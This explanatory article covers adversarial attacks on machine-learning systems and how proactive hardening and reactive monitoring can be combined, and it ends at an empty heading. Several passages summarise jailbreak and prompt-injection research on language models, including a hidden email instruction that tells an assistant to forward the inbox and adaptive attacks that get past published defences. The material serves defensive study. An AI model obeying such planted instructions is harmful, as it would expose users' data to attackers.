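# Combining Proactive Defences with Reactive Monitoring: Using Observed Attacks to Refine Attacker Models

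## What are proactive defence, reactive monitoring and an attacker model?

Email filters, fraud checks, malware scanners, security patrols and chatbot safeguards all face opponents who gain when the system makes a mistake. Their builders protect them in two ways. A proactive defence is a measure they build in before an attack occurs, based on what they expect attackers to do. Reactive monitoring means watching the system in use to detect attacks and respond to them. An attacker model is an explicit statement of the expectations behind a proactive defence, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities, costs and decision-making.

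An email filter is a good example because spammers can easily change their messages to get past it. A simple filter gives every word a weight, positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail. It adds the weights of the words in a message to a fixed starting value and blocks the message if the total is zero or more. Suppose the starting value is −2 and a message contains "winner" (+2.5), "free" (+1.5) and "click" (+1). The total is 3, so the filter blocks it. The sender then misspells "winner" as "w1nner", which takes 2.5 off the total, and adds the word "meeting", which has a weight of −2. The total drops to −1.5 and the message gets through, still readable. A manipulation is a deliberate change like this to an input, made to obtain a different decision from the system.

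Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, tested this attack using 20,000 emails, taken in date order from a public collection. They trained eight filters on the first 10,000, using two standard learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, then rewrote the spam among the next 10,000. Their simulated spammer knew every weight and changed the words with the largest weights first, which is the best possible order against a filter that only adds up weights. Without an attacker, the eight filters performed about equally well. After 30 to 50 word changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam in the test got through.

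### The parts of an attacker model

The result above holds for one imagined spammer, whom the attacker model describes. Part of that description is the attacker's goal. Biggio and colleagues sort goals by the kind of damage: letting something malicious through (an integrity violation), denying legitimate users the service (an availability violation) or extracting confidential information (a privacy violation). They also consider how specific the attacker's targets are. A spammer who sells pills wants as many messages delivered as possible and doesn't much care which ones. A firm that wanted a competitor's newsletters to land in the junk folder would be attacking the same filter with a different goal, and a defence against the pill seller might do nothing to stop it.

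Knowledge covers the filter's training data, features, learning method and final weights, as well as any feedback. A spammer can get feedback without seeing the weights by opening an account with the email provider and sending himself test messages. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), treat perfect knowledge as a worst case, which puts an upper bound on the damage. An attacker who knows less can collect similar mail, train a substitute filter and test attacks on it. Biggio and Roli doubt that an attacker ever has zero knowledge, since anyone who attacks a spam filter knows what it is for and has some idea which changes might matter.

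Ability means which inputs the attacker controls and how much he can change them. The spammer can rewrite only his own messages, and they must still advertise pills. Similarly, a malware author's disguised program must still do its damage. In their spam test, Biggio and colleagues expressed ability as a maximum number of changed words. Such a limit defines a threat set, the attacks that designers build a system to withstand. For the filter, this might be every message that a spammer can produce by changing up to 20 words in existing spam.

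An attacker model should separately include the effort and expense of each change, because counting changes treats them all as equal. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* (2011) describes how Facebook fought phishers, who steal login details through fake web pages. Early phishing messages had predictable subject lines, which made them easy to filter. The phishers then inserted punctuation, formatting tags and images, which took very little effort. Facebook added, among other signals, the network addresses the messages came from. To get around that, the phishers needed networks of hijacked computers and proxies around the world.

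The last part of an attacker model is how the attacker chooses among attacks. Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, who picks the best attack that their knowledge and ability allow. A looser assumption is quantal response, a model in which people pick better options more often, but not always. Suppose three rewriting tricks get 60%, 30% and 10% of a spammer's messages past a filter. A rational spammer who knows these figures uses the first trick every time. Under quantal response, the spammer uses the first trick most often but still sometimes uses the other two, so a defender who sees the weakest trick in use should not conclude that the spammer has a hidden reason to prefer it.

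Much of this vocabulary now appears in an official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of AI system, and the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs. These five headings don't include the attacker's costs or how the attacker chooses, which both become important once a defender tries to infer what attackers want from what they do.

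### Evasion, poisoning and attackers who adapt

The misspelt "winner" is a case of evasion, a manipulation that makes a deployed filter accept what it should block. Poisoning corrupts the data from which a system learns, and so changes its weights, which evasion leaves unchanged. Biggio and Roli recount an early demonstration in which attackers sent spam full of ordinary words. The filter learned from these messages that ordinary words were a sign of spam and began to block legitimate mail. After release, attackers can poison a filter only when its owners retrain it, for example every night on reported mail.

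A fixed attacker keeps sending the same kind of message whatever the filter does, while an adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. The usual way to test a filter is to hold back part of the collected mail and measure accuracy on it. As Biggio and colleagues point out, this relies on future mail resembling past mail. The test therefore suits fixed attackers well, but adaptive attackers deliberately break its assumption. A switch to a new technique matters more to the defender than a new variant of an old one. "W1nner", "winn3r" and "w-i-n-n-e-r" belong to one attack family, a group of attacks that are variants of one technique, and a defender can often stop a whole family with one fix. A spammer who gives up on misspelling and hides the text inside a picture has moved to a new family, which the old fix doesn't stop.

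Two more terms apply to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its legitimate ones. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email instructing an automated assistant to forward the whole inbox.

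### Two cycles

Biggio and Roli describe security as an arms race that can run in two ways. In the reactive cycle, an attacker analyses the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and develops a countermeasure, usually by retraining the filter on the new samples or adding features that detect them, and the attacker starts again.

Their example is image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word filters could not read it. As volumes grew in 2006 and 2007, defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, making them much like the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to block bots. Defenders responded by training classifiers on low-level visual features of the images. Image spam has since declined, though spammers keep inventing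 other tricks.

In the proactive cycle, before release, the designer models the attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage, builds a countermeasure if the damage is large enough to matter, and repeats. A designer who asked in 2004 what an email can carry besides words might have anticipated image spam a year early. Biggio, Fumera and Roli expect this cycle to delay each step of the reactive race, because the attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a weakness, but they don't expect it to end the race.

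Reacting to attacks does not stop the first wave of a new one, and simulation covers only the attackers that somebody thought to simulate. Biggio and Roli give an example of the second problem. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past one version, and they attributed that version's resistance to its mathematical form. Biggio, Roli and several colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, then designed an attack on detectors of that form. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable, which meant that the attacker simulated in the first test had been too weak.

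### Time to succeed and time to respond

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) distinguish proactive from reactive work by the quantity each changes. Proactive work, which they compare to thickening a vault's walls, increases the time and effort an attacker needs to succeed. Reactive work, which they compare to improving the vault's alarm, shortens the response delay, the time from the start of an attack to a working fix, including both detection and repair.

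Each one lowers the total harm. Suppose a spammer needs 10 days to find a version of his message that gets past the filter. The provider then takes 7 days to notice and 3 to repair the filter, and the spammer delivers 10,000 messages a day during those 10 days. After the repair, he starts searching again.

| Case | Days to find a way in | Response delay in days | Successful attacks in 360 days | Spam delivered |
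|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 18 | 1,800,000 |
| Proactive work doubles the search | 20 | 10 | 12 | 1,200,000 |
| Reactive work halves the delay | 10 | 5 | 24 | 1,200,000 |
| Both | 20 | 5 | 14.4 on average | 720,000 |

If P is the search time and R is the response delay, spam gets through for a share R/(P + R) of the year. Doubling P reduces that share by the same amount as halving R, but results in fewer, longer attacks.

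The balance shifts towards faster detection when attacks grow. On a social network, each stolen account helps to steal more, and Stein and colleagues show a phishing attack whose volume climbed for hours before Facebook's system detected it in hour 8. Suppose the spam in the example starts at 1,000 messages on the first day and doubles daily. It would total 1,023,000 messages over ten days but 31,000 over five, so halving the detection delay from ten days to five removes about 97% of the harm from each attack.

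Both quantities also affect whether an attack pays. Say the search costs the spammer $100 a day and each day of delivery earns him $150. At the starting point, he spends $1,000 per round and earns $1,500. Doubling the search time raises his cost to $2,000, and halving the delay cuts his income to $750. Either change alone turns his profit into a loss, so a rational spammer would stop. Stein and colleagues say that attacks end in practice when the defender makes them unprofitable.

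They divide the cycle more finely, into four phases. In the first, the attack runs undetected, and in the second it continues while the defender prepares a response. Together, these two phases make up the response delay. In the third, the response works and the attacker hasn't noticed it, and in the fourth the attacker looks for a way around it. Facebook lengthened the third phase by letting suspected phishers see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else, and the fourth by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change.

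The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a system wrongly flags or blocks. It will probably be higher for a filter built in an afternoon than for one that took longer. Stein and colleagues would still prefer a 2% rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. That choice makes sense when an attack spreads fast, but if it spreads slowly, spending a day on a better filter may be justified.

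### The combined loop

Proactive defence and reactive monitoring are less effective when used separately. For example, retraining on the latest spam fixes the filter but doesn't update the designer's assumptions about the spammer. Biggio and Roli suggest checking whether real attackers behave as the designer assumed, and using the observed attacks to improve the assumed attack strategy. Sethi and colleagues also argue for combining the two, because design choices can make later detection and repair easier or, as their tests of classifiers indicate, harder. The combined approach is a loop of six steps: assume, harden, deploy, observe, infer and update.

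The email provider first writes down an attacker model, which assumes that the spammer wants volume, can test messages from his own account, changes at most 20 words and chooses the most effective option. The attacks that fit these assumptions form the threat set. To harden the filter, the designers generate messages from that set and train on them, perhaps spreading the weight over more words so that a handful of changes cannot flip a decision. This step produces a filter and a prediction of how often attacks from the threat set should succeed and what they should look like. The provider then deploys the filter with logging switched on to record messages, decisions and complaints for study.

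To observe attacks, the provider collects spam that users report and spam that the filter blocked, then estimates the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. If 200 of 10,000 spam messages reach an inbox, the rate is 2%. The estimate is likely to be low, because unreported spam that got through looks like ordinary mail in the log.

The provider then infers which parts of the attacker model were wrong. Suppose the designers predicted a rate of 0.5%, and of the 200 messages that got through, 150 carry their text in a picture and the other 50 have about 35 altered words each. The pictures form an attack family outside the threat set, so the assumption about ability was wrong. The 35 changes suggest that the limit was set too low, perhaps because rewording takes the spammer less effort than the designers thought. This step produces a list of corrections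 to named parts of the attacker model, each with a degree of confidence, since 50 messages could come from one unusual sender.

Updating produces a quick repair and a corrected attacker model. The repair blocks the picture messages immediately, which ends the response delay. The designers take the corrected model back to the start of the loop and use it to derive a larger threat set, so they can harden the filter against picture tricks that no spammer has yet tried.

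Over many rounds, the provider can measure its learning by regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. If the updated filters let through 50,000 spam messages in a year, and the best fixed filter would have let through 40,000 when given the same mail, the regret is 10,000 messages.

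## Why is a robust design not enough on its own?

Combining hardening with monitoring makes sense only if hardening leaves some attacks to watch for. The usual argument that it does is based on the limits of robust training, which makes a system perform as well as possible against the worst attack in a threat set. Any guarantee from this training covers only that set. Designers derive the set from an attacker model, which may be wrong, and attackers have good reason to look for attacks outside the set. A system can therefore be robust against the threat set and still fail in use. This argument does not show whether monitoring would catch those failures.

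### What robust training guarantees

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express robust training as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

`min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]`

For a spam filter, x is a message and y is its correct label, spam or legitimate. D is the distribution of messages and labels, and E is the average over it. θ is the set of the filter's adjustable weights. S is the threat set, which contains the changes an attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and x + δ is the altered message. L is the loss, a number that grows as the filter's answer gets worse. For given weights, the inner maximum finds the change in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then finds the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

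If that average is close to zero, almost no change in S will fool the filter. Training often leaves the average much higher. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, even though that attack stayed inside S. Designers also usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so they train against the strongest changes their search finds, and stronger ones may exist.

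Even a perfect guarantee covers only the attacks in the set S. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 5 or more, and its designers have proved that changing one word never lowers a score by more than 1. A spam message that scores 7.5 still scores at least 5.5 after any two changes, so the filter blocks it. After three changes, the score can fall to 4.5, and the message can pass. If S contains every edit of up to two words, the proof is correct but gives no protection against a spammer who changes three.

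### When the threat set is wrong

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) compares the set S of attacks that designers train against with the set T that the attacker uses. If T lies inside S, the worst loss over T cannot exceed the worst loss over S, so the guarantee carries over. If T contains S and other attacks, the worst loss over T is at least as large, and the designers don't know how much larger. Real attackers may fit neither case. For example, a spammer might never change more than one word but also put text in pictures, which the designers left out. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) uses the term "knowledge mismatch" for a difference between the attacks a learner knows about and those it faces.

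A wrong threat set doesn't always lead to a large failure. Dai and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most a constant times how far an attacker using changes in T can move the model's features, which are the internal numbers the model computes from an input. They therefore penalised this movement during training, which improved results on images against attacks not included in training. However, designers can measure the movement only over S, so they must assume some relationship between S and T to draw any conclusion about T.

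The mismatch was much more damaging in Gmail, Google's email service. Running every advanced malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. Magika's developers had never presented it as resistant to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that changing 13 bytes could make Magika misidentify 90% of files. With Google's permission, the researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own, after removing its file extension and working around other checks. Gmail did not send the file to its PDF scanner, so a better PDF scanner would not have stopped it.

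The researchers then tried to harden Magika by training private versions against attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes, and tested them on files of 113 types. Each version resisted small changes better than before, but attacks that exceeded its training limit succeeded almost every time. Raising the limit also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% with training against 10-byte changes and to below 90% with 15. Gmail scans billions of emails a day, so even a small drop affects many users.

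Google deployed a different defence, which scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Attackers can still practise on the public version of Magika, but what they learn no longer transfers well to the private one. An attacker with a lot of computing power needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Comparing this with the earlier result of 13 bytes and 90% somewhat overstates the benefit, because only the earlier attacker knew the production model's weights. The gain is still large, and the scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

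Some attackers remain outside this threat set too. Nasr and colleagues note that the defence could still fail against someone who has full access to the system, or who has the resources to run a long search by sending files to it. They also warn that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort. A malware author can change thousands of bytes in an unused part of the file without breaking the program.

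### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

Testing could show designers that their threat set is too small, but many test against a fixed collection of known attacks. Recent work on language models suggests that such tests can greatly overstate robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

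Work from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though by smaller margins. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one model, the average success rate rose from about 22% to 42%, and on a second model the increase was roughly half as large. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that defences which did well against fixed attacks let through between about 30% and 82% of adaptive ones. The success rate against their own defence, also called AttriGuard, rose from zero to single figures, a much smaller increase, though they ran the test themselves.

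These results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand new ones. They don't predict how often attacks on a deployed system will succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave their simulated attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. He et al. consider their best-informed attacker, who knows the defence and sees how it responds, unlikely in the real world.

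### Hardening and active defence in an arms race

An attacker who adapts by trial and error must make repeated attempts, which a defender can watch for. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps. The simulated attacker could send an image classifier up to 5,000 queries and saw only the label it gave each image. An attack succeeded if it produced an image that was close to a chosen original but that the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran 100 test attacks in each condition.

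The researchers combined hardening with an active defence, which changes how the system responds while it is in use. Their active defence compares each new image with earlier suspicious ones. If the match is too close, it returns the second most likely label instead of the most likely one, which misleads the attacker without revealing that the attack was detected. The threshold for a match is set in advance in the fixed version, while the adaptive version learns to adjust it. The attacker can also either follow a fixed strategy or learn from the responses.

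The table gives the success rates of HSJA, one of the two attacks the researchers studied. "Hardened" means that they had trained the classifier against manipulated images.

| Attacker and active defence | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, hardened | Digits, ordinary | Digits, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker, no active defence | 100% | 100% | 73% | 30% |
| Adaptive attacker, no active defence | 100% | 100% | 74% | 34% |
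| Fixed attacker, fixed defence | 7% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Adaptive attacker, fixed defence | 85% | 86% | 61% | 25% |
| Both adaptive, best result for the attacker | 23% | 12% | 36% | 14% |
| Both adaptive, best result for the defender | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed defence works well only until the attacker adapts. On ordinary photographs, the attacker's success rate then rises from 7% to 85%, the same pattern as in the language-model tests. A defence that also adapts keeps it to at most 23%. The digit results are the strongest evidence for combining both kinds of protection. Against an adaptive attacker, the success rate is 34% with hardening alone, up to 36% with the adaptive defence alone, and at most 14% with both.

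Hardening appears useless on photographs partly because of how the researchers defined success. They counted an attack as successful if the altered image was within a distance of 3 from the original. After 5,000 queries, the fixed attacker reached an average distance of 0.41 on the ordinary classifier and 0.75 on the hardened one. Hardening nearly doubled the change the attacker needed, but both figures were far below the limit, so a stricter limit could have shown a benefit. Hardening also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about four percentage points, while the active defence lowered it by less than half a point.

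Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are an essential complement to hardening, based partly on a proof about HSJA. If a classifier always returns its actual prediction, the attacker can use the predictions to keep moving the adversarial image closer to the original. To prevent this, the classifier must sometimes give different outputs for the same image, depending on earlier queries. The proof assumes that the attacker can keep querying. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that active defences protect only against attacks that query the system, so they do little against someone who prepares an attack on a substitute model and submits it once. The experiments also allowed only one attack at a time and used only two datasets of small images.

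### Certified guarantees and structural limits

Certified defences avoid the weaknesses that adaptive tests expose. Each comes with a proof, like the one about two-word edits, that no change in the threat set can alter the decision on a particular input. Even a better search cannot find a successful attack on that input within the set, whereas it might if the defence had only passed tests.

The certificate still depends on the choice of threat set. Randomised smoothing, a certified method, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) point out that the designers must know the threat set to choose these alterations.

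A structural defence limits what untrusted input can do, so its designers don't have to predict what the input will contain. In CaMeL, a design for assistants that use tools such as email and web browsers, the assistant plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the instruction arrives too late to add that step to the plan, however it is worded. This answers much of the objection that designers can't foresee every attack. In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the assistant's usefulness fell by about 20% and it processed about five times as much text. The researchers were promoting a rival design, so independent measurements of both effects would be valuable.

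Attackers may still achieve their aims through actions the design permits. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a document and publish the summary, restricting the assistant to those two actions won't stop an attacker who only wants to change what it publishes. A user who tells an assistant to carry out every task in a shared file also gives control of it to anyone who can edit the file. He et al. exclude this second case from the attacks AttriGuard is meant to stop.

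If a structural defence actually removes a class of attack, monitoring for that class adds little beyond checking that the software works as intended. Monitoring is more worthwhile when an organisation chooses a less restrictive design because the structural defence would reduce the system's usefulness too much.

### When does monitoring help?

Monitoring can't always make up for a gap in the design. If a thief copies a customer database in an hour, an alert the next morning comes too late to protect the data. Monitoring is more useful against a spam campaign, because most of the harm is still to come when the provider notices it. Suppose a campaign would send the same amount of spam every day for 100 days, and the provider has a 50% chance of noticing it and having a working fix in place by the end of day 10. Monitoring would then prevent 45% of the spam on average, provided the spammer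 doesn't find a way around the fix.

Montasser and colleagues prove that learning from attacks can work even when the defender initially knows nothing about the threat set. In their model, the attacker knows the current filter and tries to fool it. After each success, the defender sees the manipulated input and its correct label, and updates the filter before the next attempt. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension of the set of filters the defender can choose from. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner if one of the available filters is always right.

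For example, suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above a cut-off, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. The defender always chooses the middle of the cut-offs that remain possible. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so the attacker succeeds at most 10 times. Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which in this example means that the worst attacker can succeed about five times against any learner, even one that knows exactly what normal messages look like.

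The upper limit holds only if one of the available filters resists every attack the attacker can make and the defender learns of every successful attack. The theorem gives no limit for sets of filters with an infinite Littlestone dimension. It also counts every successful attack equally, even though a stolen database does far more harm than a spam message. Montasser and colleagues suggest that monitoring suits systems whose owners can recognise attacks afterwards and send out updates, for example because the software runs in the cloud. Under other assumptions, reactive strategies can match planned ones, and retraining on a few observed attacks can sometimes protect against their variants.

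Researchers found the Gmail weakness by attacking the system themselves, not through monitoring, and Google changed Magika before they published. Routine monitoring might well have missed a real attack of the same kind, because a malicious file that reaches the wrong scanner and passes can look like any other delivered attachment in the log.

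## When does reacting to attacks work as well as planning ahead?

A company usually knows of more weaknesses than it can afford to fix, so its security chief has to decide where to spend its money. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a defender who starts with no attacker model and moves money towards the places attackers have already used. They proved that, under certain conditions and over enough attacks, this strategy does almost as well as the best fixed plan that someone with full knowledge of the system could have drawn up. The result challenges the usual advice to work out in advance where attackers will strike, although a large study of hospitals found an advantage for spending before a breach.

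### Attack graphs, budgets and returns

Barth and colleagues represent a company's systems as a graph, which is made of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server". Each arrow, called an edge, is an attacker's step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting point, such as the open internet. Each state carries a reward for the attacker, possibly zero, and the attack's payoff is the sum of the rewards along its path.

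The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Money spent on an edge makes that step more expensive for the attacker. How much more depends on the edge's attack surface, which measures how hard the edge is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. In symbols:

`cost(a, d) = Σ_(e∈a) d(e) / w(e)`

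`profit(a, d) = payoff(a) − cost(a, d)`

`return on attack(a, d) = payoff(a) / cost(a, d)`

Here a is the attack, d is the division of the budget, d(e) is the amount spent on edge e, and w(e) is that edge's attack surface. The sum runs over the edges on the attacker's path. If the defender spends 6 on an edge, it costs the attacker 6 when the edge's surface is 1, but 2 when the surface is 3. Profit is what the attacker has left after paying. Return on attack is what he gets for each unit he spends, which matters more than profit to an attacker choosing between several companies.

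Barth and colleagues give the example of a small data centre. An attacker must take over the web server, worth 1 to him, before he can reach the database, worth another 9. The edge to the web server has a surface of 1, while the edge to the database has a surface of only 1/9 because the database accepts a much simpler set of requests. With a budget of 2, the attacker's returns are as follows.

| Spent on web server | Spent on database | Return from web server alone | Return from going on to the database |
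|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the defender spends the whole budget on the more valuable target, the attacker can take the web server at no cost. Spending it all at the entrance makes the database cheap to attack for anyone who gets in. The even split is the best defence here because no attack then has a return above 1.

In this model, each extra unit of defence spending on an edge adds the same amount to the attacker's cost, but no amount of spending closes the edge completely. Barth and colleagues justify this as a manager's view, in which many small fixes add up to a smooth increase in cost, though they accept that the effect of a single patch is more like a sudden jump. The model therefore fits structural defences poorly, because they remove a route altogether.

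### Moving the budget after each attack

In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their surfaces are, but never learns the rewards and knows nothing about edges that no attacker has used yet.

After each attack, the defender recalculates the division in three steps:

1. Give every known edge a score by adding 1/w(e) for each attack that has used it.
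2. Turn each score into a weight, (1/β)^score, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result is that edge's share of the budget.

This kind of method is called multiplicative update because each new attack multiplies an edge's weight. Suppose all surfaces are 1 and β stays at 0.5, so each attack doubles the weight. Attackers have used edge A three times, B and C once each, and D never. The weights of A, B and C are 8, 2 and 2, totalling 12. A gets 67% of the budget, B and C get 17% each, and D gets nothing.

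If the next attack uses B, its weight rises to 4 and the shares become 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. A defender who chased the latest attack would have moved everything to B and left A undefended. This method differs from the bug-chasing that critics of reactive security have in mind because it shifts the shares gradually.

The parameter β controls how strongly the defender reacts. A value near 0 puts almost the whole budget on the edge with the highest score, while a value near 1 spreads it almost evenly over the known edges. For their theorem, Barth and colleagues let β rise towards 1 as attacks accumulate. With ten known edges of surface 1, after 100 attacks each recorded attack on an edge multiplies that edge's weight by about 1.21, and after 10,000 attacks by about 1.02.

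### The guarantee in numbers

The theorem limits the defender's regret, measured here as the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender minus his average profit against the best fixed division of the same budget:

`average gap ≤ B √(ln n / 2T) + B (ln n + m) / T`

T is the number of attacks, n is the number of edges in the whole graph, ln is the natural logarithm, and m is the average of 1/w(e) over all the edges. With ten edges and surfaces of 1, the gap after 100 attacks is at most 0.107B + 0.033B, or about 0.14 of the budget. After 10,000 attacks it is at most about 0.011 of the budget. The part that contains m arises because an unknown edge has no defence when it is first attacked.

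This limit applies to any sequence of attacks, even if the attacker is irrational, or knows the method and sees how the defender has divided the budget before each attack. Barth and colleagues took most of the proof from online learning theory. Their main addition was a way to handle edges that the defender doesn't know about at the start.

Whether a gap of 0.14B is small depends on where the attacks fall. Suppose each of the ten edges leads from the internet to a different target. If 100 attacks all use the same edge, the best fixed plan spends the whole budget on that edge and costs the attacker B per attack, so the reactive defender must cost the attacker at least 0.86B per attack on average. If the 100 attacks are spread evenly across the edges, no fixed plan can cost the attacker more than 0.1B per attack on average. The permitted gap is larger than that, so the guarantee doesn't rule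 out a reactive defence that costs the attacker nothing. After 10,000 evenly spread attacks, the gap is small enough that the reactive defender must cost the attacker at least 0.089B per attack on average.

A second theorem bounds the attacker's return on attack. His overall return against the reactive defender, divided by his return against the best fixed plan, eventually falls to within any chosen margin of 1. For a margin of 10% in the ten-target example, the theorem requires about 2.4 million attacks, although the profit theorem implies that about 15,000 are enough in this case. That number is realistic for a spam filter or a bank's login page, but far too high for a firm that detects a dozen intrusions a year.

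Better algorithms can't remove this wait. Barth and colleagues consider an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between two equally well-rewarded edges. Past attacks contain no information about the next one, so a reactive defender has, on average, half its budget on the edge that is attacked. After 100 tosses, however, the more popular edge will have had about 54 attacks on average, and a planner with hindsight would have put the whole budget there. This advantage of 4 attacks in 100 is due to luck, but it counts as regret, and no reactive method can avoid it.

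The proof also requires every surface to be at least 1, and the database's surface in the earlier example is smaller than that. Multiplying all surfaces and the budget by 9 fixes this without changing any of the attacker's costs, but it makes the main term of the limit nine times as large.

### Where planners do worse

The fixed plan in these theorems comes from a planner who knows everything about the system, but real planners have to guess what attackers want. Barth and colleagues use a star graph to show how much this guessing can weaken a defence. The graph's edges have equal surface and lead from the starting point to separate targets, called leaves. Only one leaf is worth anything to the attacker.

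In an example with 20 leaves and a budget of 100, a planner who doesn't know which leaf is valuable puts 5 on each, so each attack costs the attacker 5. An informed planner puts the whole budget on the valuable leaf, so each attack there costs 100. The attacker's return is therefore 20 times higher against the uninformed planner, a factor equal to the number of leaves. The reactive defender has no defence in place for the first attack, then puts the whole budget on the leaf the attacker chose. Over 100 attacks on the valuable leaf, the attacker pays 500 against the uninformed planner, 9,900 against the reactive defender and 10,000 against the informed planner.

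Most planners know more than this about what attackers want. A hospital, for example, can guess that thieves prefer medical records to staff holiday calendars. If the planner correctly narrows the 20 leaves down to four, the factor falls from 20 to 4. But if the valuable leaf is not among the four, the attacker faces no defence. The reactive defender avoids both spreading defences too thinly and guessing wrong, as long as the attacker doesn't feign interest in another target.

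Planners can also be wrong about how attackers weigh costs. Suppose one target is worth 1 and another 10, both edges have a surface of 1, and the budget is 9. Against an attacker who wants the highest profit, the best plan is to spend everything on the larger target, which leaves him a profit of 1 from either target. But if he cares about return on attack, the ratio of payoff to cost, this plan gives him an unlimited return because the smaller target costs nothing to attack. A plan built for that attacker would hold his return to about 1.2. The reactive defender uses the same method in both cases and doesn't need to know which kind of attacker it faces.

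Attackers also overlook flaws. A software company that finds five equally serious flaws in its product might divide its repair work equally among them, even if attackers have found and used only one. If the company reacted to real attacks, it would fix that one first.

### What happens when a condition fails

Barth and colleagues' result depends on the defender surviving the early attacks. The theorem measures the attacker's profit and leaves out the defender's losses, which can be much larger. With ten separate targets, the attacker can make up to ten attacks that meet no defence. If each costs $5,000 to clean up, the defender pays up to $50,000 to learn where the targets are, which hardly matters over thousands of attacks. But if one of the ten destroys the only copy of the company's records, the company may not survive to use what it learned. Barth and colleagues say that reactive security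 is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks.

The defender must also be able to move the budget without penalty. A manager can often reassign staff from firewall rules to database access within days, but a three-year software contract ties up the money. Suppose a company is first attacked at A and responds by committing its entire budget to A for three years. The attacker then moves to B, where no defence spending raises the attacker's costs. The best fixed plan for those later attacks would have put everything on B, so the gap between that plan and the company's stays close to the full budget per attack, however many attacks follow.

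The method fails less visibly when attacks go undetected. If attackers use A three times openly and D fifty times undetected, D still has no weight and gets no money. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a simulation study, identified a related problem for organisations that invest in incident response only after incidents mount up. Building the capability takes time, and meanwhile a self-reinforcing loop keeps managers unaware of the risks. One plausible mechanism is that an organisation with weak detection records few incidents, so its managers see little reason to pay for better detection.

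The theorem compares the reactive defender with a plan that never changes, which is a weak benchmark when attackers change method. Suppose there are two edges, A and B, and the attacker uses A 100 times, then B 100 times. The reactive defender does at least as well as any fixed plan, because a fixed plan can cost the attacker at most half the budget per attack on average. But the reactive defender still gives B less than 3% of the budget for the first 60 attacks on B, because of the 100 earlier attacks on A. A planner who switched once, at the right moment, would have cost the attacker nearly twice as much in total.

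Barth and colleagues state that similar results hold against a planner who may reallocate a fixed number of times, though they omit the proof. They also advise security chiefs to give older attacks exponentially less importance. This is sensible against an adaptive attacker, but their main algorithm counts every past attack equally.

### When waiting is rational

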